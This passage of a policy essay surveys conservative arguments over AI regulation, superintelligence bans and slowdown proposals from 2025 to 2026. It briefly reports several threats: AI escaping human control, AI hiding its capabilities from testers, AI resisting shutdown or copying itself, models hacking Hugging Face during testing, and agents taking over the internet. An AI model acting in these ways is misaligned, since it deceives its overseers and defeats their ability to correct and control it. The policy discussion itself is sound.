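Miller thought regulations and treaties would not be enough without "the moral courage to label ASI [artificial superintelligence] as Evil". He called for a worldwide campaign to stigmatize and ostracize ASI's developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". When Sankar's panel took questions, Miller told him that the industry consisted largely of "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists".

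In a comment under Miller's post, Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong contributor, wrote that he had expected to support the talk because he liked the idea of reaching out to conservatives, but found it "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the AI safety community. Miller had listed "Rationalists", the community around LessWrong, among the believers in the new god. Members of that community were warning about superintelligence long before most politicians had heard of it. Sotala expected the talk to lead sympathetic listeners to discount the people who had worked hardest on AI safety and governance.

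Miller replied that moral stigma is "the main lever of social power that we have". He thought technical safety work had no chance of slowing AI down, and said it often serves as "safety-washing", which lets companies look responsible while they race ahead. He thought much of the community was naive and that bad actors in the industry were manipulating it.

Sotala makes the stronger argument in this exchange. Miller's case about survival relies on the estimates of AI safety experts, and an audience that has just heard Rationalists described as part of a cult has a reason to ignore those experts. His ban would also need them to tell governments which projects are getting close to superintelligence. Miller may be right that safety work has not slowed the companies, and stigma might make it harder for the companies to recruit. But he could have directed the stigma only at the people building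 superintelligence, and not at those trying to prevent a disaster.

Ball had a different worry about the mood of the conference. He told Nguyen that people can reasonably discuss how to make chatbots safer for children, but not if the real aim is "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists".

### Bovard, Hawley and Bannon at the same conference

According to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025), speakers on technology at earlier conferences had talked mostly about censorship, the size of tech companies and their effect on American culture. In 2025 several turned to transhumanism. Rachel Bovard, of the Conservative Partnership Institute, made it a theme of her opening speech, saying, "By definition, there is no such thing as a transhuman conservative." She advised young men on the tech right who liked the idea of "lab grown CRISPR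 babies", meaning children with edited genes, to throw away their phones and talk to more girls.

Bovard defined transhumanism as the belief that technology can raise human capacities "beyond current human limitations", which, read strictly, includes vaccines. The American Conservative objected that the term covers both the odd longevity habits of a few rich men and technological progress in general. Bovard's examples suggest that she was thinking mainly of changes to the human body. That is a separate issue from superintelligence, since a country could outlaw gene-edited babies and still race to build a superhuman machine.

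Senator Josh Hawley argued on 4 September that AI would give people who despise manual workers power over everyone else. He spoke hours before Trump gave a dinner for two dozen technology leaders a few blocks away. Hawley began with Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. He then turned to the biologist and eugenicist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley stressed the word "few". He argued that people who want to overcome common limits end up despising the farmers and construction workers who work with their bodies. Smartphones and social media, he said, had already begun to give such people power over everyone else.

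He said that AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe", so his case depends on AI's effects, not on anyone's secret motives, and his history of the idea matters less than it seems to. The effects he described require only AI that companies already have or may soon have. He predicted that self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work almost instantly, along with many others who drive for a living.

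Hawley called for restrictions on AI but not a ban. He wanted to reserve most jobs for humans, including driving, signing contracts, acting as a legal agent and advising on critical medical treatment. Companies would have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. He also wanted people to be able to sue companies that used their data, and he called for age checks on chatbots and government inspection of all frontier models.

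The American Conservative called the limits on automation "idiotic". It argued that they would mainly help businesses that want cheap foreign labor and unions that oppose Trump's other policies, and that Hawley needed a frightening enemy to sell his version of populism, as earlier conservatives had used communism to sell theirs. The economics writer James Pethokoukis answered Hawley in his newsletter Faster, Please! by recalling an earlier essay in which the senator had contrasted the Moon landing with shallow gadgets. Since then, Pethokoukis wrote, American companies had restored the country's ability to reach space, developed a pandemic vaccine and built AI that might help cure diseases. These achievements are evidence that innovation isn't shallow, but they don't help truckers who lose their jobs.

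Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, suggested that conservatives help the trucker by working with labor unions, because unions have long experience of confronting technological change. According to Littlejohn, Toscano borrowed Polanyi's idea of a "double movement", in which markets spread and society organizes to protect itself, and he wanted the administration to bring both sides into government to negotiate.

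Bannon gave the closing remarks and sounded more moderate than he had on his show. He granted that AI "could have tremendous upsides" but called it a "bottomless pit" whose downside nobody understands. He also doubted the loyalty of people in Silicon Valley to the United States and did not want them "making decisions for the American people". This second objection is about who is in charge, so a government takeover of the companies might resolve it.

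### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Nationalization appears as a possibility in the bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on 29 September, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would cover any AI system whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it would work as follows:

1. The Department of Energy would set up a testing program within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets).
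2. Testers would try to break through each model's safeguards. They would estimate how likely it was to escape human control, help a foreign adversary build weapons, or deceive its operators by hiding what it can do.
3. Nobody could release a covered system without meeting these duties. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.
4. Within 360 days the energy secretary would recommend permanent rules to Congress. The program would also prepare options, including "potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.
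5. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bar on release applies only to companies that don't cooperate, so a company could still sell a model that did badly on every test if it had taken part and supplied what the department asked for. The bar also covers only release outside the company, so developers could keep using a dangerous model internally. Testing would produce the kind of signal that makes waiting worthwhile, but the department could not act on it until Congress passed another law.

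The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can work on its own for long periods toward broad goals, matches or exceeds humans at most mental tasks, and may be able to change itself in ways that could defeat human control. The definition also covers systems that could easily be modified to have all three features. The first two would also describe a capable AGI, but the third limits the term to systems that people might be unable to stop.

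Advocates of a much stronger measure still welcomed the bill as a way to build an institution that could watch AI closely. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the website of MIRI, the research institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, called the bill "an exciting step" with a few small flaws. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

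On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories call for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes a preamble that describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Under that definition the ban would still allow AGI, so it would not prevent the unemployment that Miller expects AGI to cause.

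The signers from the right included Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Reuters saw their support as a sign of growing unease on the populist right (*US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, carried by The Star, 2025). Two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, also signed. Moore was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Signers from the other side of politics included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Acemoglu signed too, despite his suspicion of the companies' talk. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

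In an earlier open letter to Trump, Moore and the pastor Samuel Rodriguez had asked for the rapid development of "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases" and opposed only "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", as TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reported. In a comment on the statement, quoted in Chase Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), Kim warned against racing to superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves open the possibility of building it with such parameters.

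The conditions fit some conservative arguments better than others. If scientists learned to control superintelligence, the first condition would be met and Miller's argument about survival would lose its force. His arguments about work, marriage and religion would still stand, because they concern a machine that does what its makers intend. A conservative who signed for those reasons has to rely on continued public opposition. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 30% of American adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% said that developers should first confirm they could make it safe and controllable. The second group, a slight majority of the combined 64%, might therefore change their minds if developers confirmed this.

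Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description understates the demand, since the text uses the word "prohibition". But the demand is narrow, as Mowshowitz argues, because it would not stop anyone from building ordinary AI. Skeptics who think superintelligence is decades away should expect it to restrict almost nothing for years.

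Ball objected that no country could enforce the ban alone and that a world body able to do so would have almost unchecked power. Conservatives have particular reason to take this seriously, since enthusiasm for world government was one of the things Buckley wanted to stop. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that child labor is much easier to police. He also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had only opposed ever building superintelligence. He objected to the wording about safety because he did not see how researchers could show that a superintelligence was safe without doing much of the research the ban would forbid.

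A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the two conditions. Probably very few had, and applying such a rule to all inventions would have stopped most of them. The signatories would apply it only to superintelligence, which its own developers warn might kill everyone.

### Stewardship without a stop

The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI*, an essay in the online magazine of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank in California, shares much of Miller's alarm and rejects his tone. It describes the danger that AI will pursue harmful goals as "original sin in silicon", on the theory that machines made by fallen people will inherit their faults. It recommends "stewardship", which it distinguishes from both utopian enthusiasm and a Luddite refusal of technology, and it offers three principles:

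- Smaller bodies should do whatever they can do well, so states can experiment with AI rules, but dangers to human existence need federal and international coordination.
- The United States should lead in AI and build liberty, dignity and the consent of the governed into it.
- People should decide with future generations in mind, following Burke's idea of society as a partnership of the living, the dead and those not yet born.

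The essay concludes that AGI demands "not that we stop history but that we remember its lessons," but in practice its position is closer to a ban than that suggests. Under its third principle, Americans might choose not to build some capabilities, especially any that could escape human control, and an uncontrollable superintelligence is the clearest example. A reader could accept every principle in the essay and also sign the October statement.

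The essay and Miller disagree mainly about American leadership. Miller thought that a superintelligence made in America would ruin the country just as surely as one made in China, so nobody would gain by winning the race. The essay assumes that Americans can give AI good values if they try, which is hard to reconcile with its warning that AI will inherit human sin. It looks for an answer in the Founders, who limited the power of government because they knew that men are not angels. But checks and balances work among officeholders of roughly equal ability, who can resist one another. The essay expects superintelligence to be as far above human intelligence as humans are above snails, and it does not explain how people could check such a machine once it existed.

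## Campaigns, churches and think tanks, January to August 2026

During 2025, conservatives who wanted limits on AI mostly gave speeches, wrote essays and signed statements that other people had drafted. By the summer of 2026 they had organizations, allies with advertising money, and a specific request for the president. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that had issued both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence, did much of the early organizing. From 26 to 28 January it brought about 90 people to New Orleans to agree on a set of principles for AI.

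### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a gathering whose guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials and the progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Many of the industry's leaders had attended its 2017 conference, which produced 23 principles for AI research that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures program, told Nguyen that it left companies out on purpose this time because their size and money eventually let them dominate any discussion they join.

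The guests agreed quickly. Joe Allen, who had become a senior fellow at a new group called Humans First, was surprised by how little they disputed, and even the least popular position won 94% approval. This was partly because the institute had invited people who were already fed up with the technology companies. The vote is therefore good evidence that critics on the left and right agree with one another, but not that the principles would survive bargaining with the companies that would have to follow them.

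The institute published the result on 4 March. Its press release, Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), lists supporting organizations including the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and the Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Beck, Moore, Kim and Susan Rice, who had all signed the 2025 statement, endorsed the result, as did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

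Most of the 33 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) concern how companies design their products and who pays for harm. Companies would have to label AI content that people could mistake for human work, for example, and no AI system could become a legal person. Four principles would stop or hold back something:

- A prohibition on developing superintelligence would last until the world met the two conditions in the 2025 statement.
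- Nobody could design an AI system able to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
- Independent overseers would review highly autonomous systems before development if it was not obvious that people could control them, and could forbid them.
- Companies would have to test chatbots before release, "like drugs", for effects such as increased suicidal thinking.

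The second of these has no expiry condition, which makes it stricter in one respect than the prohibition on superintelligence. It could also affect the industry sooner. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and the effect of a law based on this principle would depend on how much human direction keeps that work from being "autonomous". The third would apply before a company trained a model, unlike most proposals for government approval.

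The declaration commits its signers to little. They agreed with "the spirit of" its principles, and it does not define superintelligence, set dates or provide for an enforcement agency. This vagueness probably allowed Bannon and a teachers' union to support the same document, and it is unclear whether they would agree on legislation.

The institute also commissioned a poll from the firm Tavern Research. Nguyen reports that support for the principles ranged from 69% to 80%, while Hardin gives 83% for the statement that humanity must remain in control of AI. Respondents could agree with such statements without giving anything up, so the results are weak evidence of how many voters would accept slower medical research or more expensive products to keep that control. The institute backed the principles with up to $8 million of advertising in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.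 As a charity it cannot endorse candidates, so it had to leave electoral work to other groups.

### The Humans First letter

Humans First, which calls itself a conservative social movement, made a narrower demand. On 15 May the group, chaired by longtime Tea Party activist and Trump supporter Amy Kremer, sent Trump a letter from more than 60 of his allies. Around three dozen of them were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The signers wanted mandatory testing and government approval of "potentially dangerous" frontier models before companies deployed them. Bannon said the letter "takes us next level", according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

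They wrote that the government strictly controls nuclear materials and rigorously certifies aircraft, and that AI systems that can help design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure deserve "the same seriousness and care". They added that the companies could not be trusted to police themselves, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI had by then agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models, but the agreements were voluntary.

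Comparing AI testing to aircraft inspection makes AI testing seem more reliable than it is. Aircraft inspectors check a design for kinds of failure that engineers have learned about over a century, often from crashes. People testing a new AI model have a few years of experience and can miss an ability they did not think to look for. This is a reason to put limited trust in a government approval, but hardly a reason to have no test.

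The signers also asked for approval before deployment, but some of the danger comes earlier. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July were still being tested, so a rule about deployment alone would not have applied to them.

The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Geoffrey Miller among the signers, along with Michael Toscano and an official of the Future of Life Institute. Miller had called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but the rule he now supported would let companies keep training such a system and require government approval before release. He may not have changed his mind, since people who want a ban can reasonably support licensing as a first step. It is also much easier to find 60 Trump allies who support licensing than 60 who support a worldwide ban.

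### The order of 2 June

The signers wanted Trump to act by executive order, but he probably could not have granted what they asked. Ten days before they sent the letter, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier had argued in the legal publication Lawfare that the administration had no authority to require vetting of frontier models. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed a voluntary route through existing federal bodies. If Ball and Frazier are right, only Congress could provide what Humans First wanted.

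The White House was already working on its own executive order and planned a signing for 21 May, but Trump called it off that day. He said the United States was ahead and he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", as quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June.

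Under the signed order, developers may choose to give the government early access to "covered frontier models". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes a clause under which nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, so Humans First got neither of the things it asked for. The rejected draft had contained the same prohibition, so it would not have created the approval powers the signers wanted either. The main change from the draft went against them. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted a limit of 14 days.

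Trump's officials then held back models anyway. By late July, Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities worrying. The signers of the May letter wanted the government to be able to block or delay finished models, but it had done so without a public standard.

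Officials were supposed to design the voluntary framework by 1 August. On 9 September, 28 organizations wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. The coalition, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that a confidential process shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and shut out smaller laboratories. The signers included two free-market groups, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, as well as the Alliance for Secure AI, whose Brendan Steinhauser had signed the May letter asking for government approval. People who want officials to have a veto and people who fear one can agree that any veto should follow published rules.

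### Pope Leo's encyclical and its American readers

In May, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching. Leo is American, but he was writing as head of a worldwide church, and his views do not match those of either American party. He described a choice between building "a new Tower of Babel" and building a city where God and humanity live together. He thinks technology can relieve suffering and open new possibilities, but goes wrong when it denies the "capacity for relationship and love" that is essential to human beings.

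PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* quotes Pope Leo telling an audience at the Vatican that AI "demands to be disarmed" and freed from "logics" that make it an instrument of domination. This language is hard to reconcile with the view that technology is neutral, meaning that its effects depend entirely on the user. It implies that AI already has a purpose built into it, though in his account people put that purpose there and can remove it. He also denounced a "culture of power" behind the AI race and held that nobody may entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI.

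Leo warned about job losses and proposed retraining. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) objects that retraining suits small disruptions, and that Leo did not take seriously the possibility that AI could transform the whole economy. This is the secular version of Miller's complaint that AGI would learn any new job before a displaced worker could. The essay also calls the encyclical dated, with too much about algorithmic bias and water use. Its objection to retraining is stronger, because a church that considers work part of human dignity needs an answer for a world with little paid work.

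American conservatives drew different lessons from the text. Leo's passage on weapons put him at odds with the Trump administration, whose armed forces were using AI to choose targets in Iran. In the introduction to an August paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Joel Thayer quoted with approval Leo's choice between Babel and the city of God. He also endorsed Trump's policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance", without discussing there how it fits with the pope's wish to free AI from domination. Leo's objection to the AI race itself makes it difficult to reconcile the two by arguing that he meant domination over persons and Trump meant leadership among nations.

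Geoff Shullenberger wrote in Compact that religious thinkers, including Pope Leo, had understood AI better than its progressive critics. His colleague Gregory Conti seemed less satisfied with Leo, judging by the title of his own Compact article, "What Pope Leo Should Have Said About AI".

Evangelicals had started out closer to the industry. In a 2025 open letter to Trump, quoted by Fox News, Moore and the pastor Samuel Rodriguez wrote, "We do not want to see the AI revolution slowing," and said they wanted it to accelerate responsibly. But in *Christianity in the Age of AI* they also wrote that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world in which work is no longer necessary, a worry that Leo shares. By March 2026 Moore had endorsed two documents that would prohibit superintelligence for now. These endorsements are consistent with the 2025 letter, since a person can want faster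 cures and still oppose superintelligence.

### Conti's case for rejection

Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, published an essay that summer in Compact, where he is an editor-at-large. He called proposals for tests, treaties and partial nationalization salutary but thought they misjudged the danger, because they address harms still to come, mostly to jobs and security. He was concerned with what he called anthropomorphic AI, models that mimic human personality, emotion and thought, as chatbots already on sale do. "The appropriate conservative response is rejection, not regulatory fiddling," he wrote. He wanted to limit the spread of these models wherever they compete with human writers and artists, and to end the pursuit of superintelligence.

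His central claim is that widespread AI is incompatible with a free society. He gives several reasons, and they are of uneven strength.

The first argument is about power. Governments grant rights to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Political scientists speak of a "resource curse" in countries where oil pays for the state, because a ruler with oil money needs his people's consent less. Conti expects AI to have the same effect if it supplies most of a country's wealth and fights its wars. The argument is serious, and it applies even if the machines are perfectly safe. But it depends on AI replacing nearly all labor, so it supports stopping AGI much more strongly than limiting today's chatbots.

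Conti's second reason does concern technologies already in use. He argues that a powerful technology rarely stays optional for long. About fifteen years ago, only a third of Americans with mobile phones had smartphones. Many jobs and schools now effectively require one, though Congress never passed a law mandating it. People who would prefer that nobody had smartphones still have to buy one.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a worker dislikes using AI as much as he would dislike losing $3,000 a year. He gains $5,000 in pay at his colleagues' expense if only he uses it, and loses $5,000 if only they do. Whatever they choose, he is $2,000 better off using it. His colleagues reason the same way, so everyone uses AI and the pay advantages cancel out. Each worker is then $3,000 worse off than if nobody had started, and a rule against AI would help them all.

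The example assumes that AI only moves money from one worker to another. If it also makes each worker productive enough to earn $4,000 more, everyone is $1,000 better off with AI, and the rule does harm. Whether the rule helps therefore depends largely on whether AI produces something valuable or only helps people compete. Conti would not accept that this comparison settles the matter, since he thinks no economic gain makes up for people no longer choosing their own words. But he is then asking the state to impose his view of what matters on many people who use chatbots gladly.

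Conti also connects freedom with foresight. He says people need some idea of what the future holds to choose responsibly, and AI changes so fast that parents and teachers no longer know what to advise the young. He quotes Burke's fear that broken continuity would leave people "little better than the flies of summer". Unpredictable change makes planning harder, but wars, recessions and earlier inventions did too, and people remained free in the ordinary sense. This argument supports slowing AI down, but Conti needs his other arguments to justify rejecting AI.

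Enforcement is a further difficulty. Conti reasons that conservatives distrust regulators, so they cannot consistently let AI advance and count on regulators to fix it later. The same distrust is a reason to doubt his own proposal, because somebody would have to decide which systems are anthropomorphic, which of them compete with human authors, and what to do about a novelist who uses one in private. Officials would have less discretion under a flat ban on superintelligence than under a limit on machine-written prose, which would give them a great deal in an area where Americans have good reason to want them to have none.

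### Ball, Shullenberger and the Industrial Revolution

Dean Ball says he opposes almost all AI regulation, but in early 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, wrote in the New York Times in favor of guardrails against catastrophic risks. Accelerationists denounced him as a turncoat. His reply, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), describes an "irreconcilable tension" between his libertarian and conservative beliefs. As a classical liberal, he regards the state as a tragic necessity, and he is intrigued that AI might one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new forms of civilization possible. As a conservative, he finds this frightening because he distrusts all top-down projects to remake the world, including libertarian ones.

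Shullenberger quoted the passage in Compact, in a post prompted by the founding document of AEI's council on AI ethics. He asked why a classical liberal should find the idea attractive, since classical liberals also oppose top-down projects. He connected Ball's remark with the "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency. Shullenberger argued that many people in the AI industry have absorbed this idea and think they may be building such an agency. Free-market thinkers tell governments to leave business alone because they believe intervention leads toward tyranny, but if a business is building the instrument of world government, leaving it alone may also lead to tyranny.

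Ball replied that he does not think a singleton is likely. He suggested the Industrial Revolution as the best precedent for AI. In his view, it remade the world in ways nobody could have predicted, and much of it was "done to people rather than by them", but it turned out for the better. He said a reasonable person at the time, perhaps Ball himself, would not have been crazy to oppose it, and he asked what a classical liberal of that period should have thought. Shullenberger called this well put and said he had quoted Ball because Ball set out the tension more honestly than most accelerationists do.

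The reply about the singleton answers Shullenberger's most dramatic charge but not his general one, since a few companies could remake society without any of them ruling the world. The historical comparison is more useful, but it is weak as a prediction. The Industrial Revolution is a single case, and Ball judges it with hindsight that the people living through it lacked. Many of those who suffered through its early decades never saw the gains.

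Conti draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He observes that industrial change took decades, which gave societies time to learn by trial and error how to live with factories, and he doubts that AI will leave time for this. He and Ball disagree less about the value of the past than about speed, so Polanyi's question about whether people can adjust as fast as things change applies directly. Someone who accepts Ball's precedent could still favor a slowdown, because industrial change was slow by comparison.

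### Directing AI without halting it

The America First Policy Institute offered Republicans a way to share the public's unease without opposing the president. In *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI*, Thayer (2026) bases his policy on economic abundance, AI-assisted work, the protection of children and national security. He defines flourishing as the free use of a person's natural powers to pursue goods such as truth, love and community. He puts the family first among communities, so he holds that AI must strengthen it and must not replace the people in it. He argues that companies' incentives make them ill-suited to uphold this standard, so the government has to provide some order.

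Thayer's examples of AI that meets the standard are concrete. Better cancer diagnosis lets grandparents see more of their grandchildren's lives. Translators at the University of Southern California's Greek Room project use AI to help draft Scripture in languages with little written material, and by his figures about 2,660 languages still lacked adequate access to the Bible in mid-2025. Companies that want to build data centers should hire local businesses and improve the local power grid. For guardrails, he proposes measures such as these:

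- age verification, and parental oversight of AI companions
- antitrust enforcement against companies whose algorithms collude
- restrictions on AI from hostile countries
- rules against discrimination for the large models on which other products run

None of these rules would limit how capable an American model may become or how soon a company may build it. Yet Thayer cites a poll in which 63% of American adults said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Some of the 63% may be worried about their children's chatbots, and his rules would help them, but the rules would not change the pace of AI development, which the poll asked about.

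Thayer holds that a tool gets its value from the goals it serves and that people set those goals, though he concedes that AI is increasingly becoming more than a conventional tool. Conti would answer that a technology can change people's choices whatever its makers intended, as the smartphone did. Thayer's approach is sound for products that their makers can control, such as a companion app with an age check. But telling developers to choose good goals does not solve the problem if they cannot reliably give a very capable system the goals they choose, which is the danger that frightened Miller.

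## The slowdown dispute among conservatives, September to December 2026

Until September 2026, conservatives who wanted AI slowed were asking the government to hold back companies that wanted to go faster. Then the heads of the leading companies asked for a slowdown themselves, and conservatives had to decide whether to believe them.

### What happened in September

In the second week of the month Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic because he thought the company was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 172 million views, The Week reported. People still in the industry agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic (keeping AI systems' goals in line with human ones), put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above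 10%. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless governments regulated AI or companies slowed down together.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published a call to slow the whole AI industry, warning that within a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies backed him, according to The American Conservative.

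Republican leaders mostly turned them down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that weekend that the companies should police their own safety and that a moratorium would let China get ahead. He said he would call the House back to vote on AI "if we had the solution", but he did not want Congress to write rules for something it did not yet understand. Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Johnson wanted to start with a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies.

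On Monday Trump went further, writing "I am the Hoax Buster" on Truth Social and likening the fear that AI will destroy the world to "the Global Warming Scam". In a second post, quoted in the Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue*, he blamed the "hoax" on Democrats. But the warnings had come from inside the AI companies, and Musk, who agreed with them, was a Trump donor. In another post Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president with a high IQ. Vice President JD Vance was less dismissive of the danger, but in his remark about "building Frankenstein" he left it to the companies to stop.

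On 15 September the Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly, a day of speeches in support of the declaration it had published in March. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes nearly 300 people in a Washington ballroom, among them clergy, Hollywood actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Coxon had planned to appear but withdrew. Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, and Steve Bannon spoke directly after him.

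Bannon talked mostly about power. "We're not doomers," he said, but he refused to give the heads of the AI companies "carte blanche", because they have money and influence without the public's trust. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". In 2025 he had said that AI must be stopped. At the assembly he asked for tougher restrictions and a quarantine of American AI from China, with no exchange of chips or knowledge and no Chinese nationals in American laboratories.

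Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI. Such a treaty would probably need inspectors and regular contact between the two countries' experts, which Bannon's quarantine would cut off. Sanders and Bannon could support the same domestic law, such as one on mandatory testing, but neither could accept the other's foreign policy.

Within days, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) lists several of them. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the 2025 halt to state AI laws, said the danger was "not a hoax". John Kennedy, who had proposed one of the kill-switch bills, spoke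 of "The Terminator risk", the possibility that AI systems could become something like an independent species and stop working for people. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up.

Rogers was unusual in asking for a slower pace. Most of the others agreed that the danger was real but not on what to do. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Other Republicans did not believe the warnings. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found members of Congress who trusted the technology, distrusted the biggest companies and dismissed talk of apocalypse as a money grab. Johnson suspected election politics, pointing out that the vote was 49 days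 away. The House went home early that week and did not plan to return until after the election.

Trump maintained his position, telling the United Nations on 22 September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seemed to mean AI in general.

### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

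Conservatives who opposed a slowdown most often argued that the leading companies wanted the government to protect them from competitors. National Review's editors wrote that they "remain suspicious of early movers who call for government regulation". They argued that Amodei and Altman, as industry leaders, would benefit if Washington turned their companies into "virtual utilities", like power companies that face no competition in their territory.

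*The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is*, a 2026 column in the conservative outlet PJ Media, argues that AI companies have a good reason to want a government that keeps rivals out, because they have spent so much and can lose their customers so easily. Apple and Google have what investors call a "moat", something that keeps customers from leaving, because switching from an iPhone to an Android phone means moving data, apps and subscriptions. AI companies have no comparable moat. The columnist sent Anthropic's Claude links to five of his columns, and within minutes it could edit in his voice, whereas a year earlier ChatGPT had needed weeks. The industry's total capital spending, including data centers, came to about $450 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 range from $700 billion to $870 billion.

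The column adds that American railroads used federal regulation to guarantee their profits in the nineteenth century. It also repeats Marc Andreessen's account of meetings with Biden administration officials, who he says told him that AI would be a business of "two or three big companies working closely with the government" and that he should not fund AI start-ups. Andreessen is paraphrasing and makes his living from start-ups, so his account deserves limited weight. If it is accurate, the plan he describes is very close to what National Review's editors feared.

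James Czerniawski, who works on technology policy at the Consumer Choice Center, argues in Blaze Media that rules favor big companies even if nobody intends it, because large firms can absorb the cost of complying and have more influence over common standards. As a hypothetical example, if government approval cost $50 million for each model, a company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of its sales on one approval, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend 50%.

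A law can avoid much of this by covering only the largest models, as the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill does. Anyone who can pay to train a model that large can probably pay for a test. But whether a slowdown entrenches the leaders also depends on whom it slows, which the critics seldom discuss. Suppose a leading company's best model scores 100 on some scale, a challenger's scores 80, and each company gains 20 points a year, so the challenger is one year behind.

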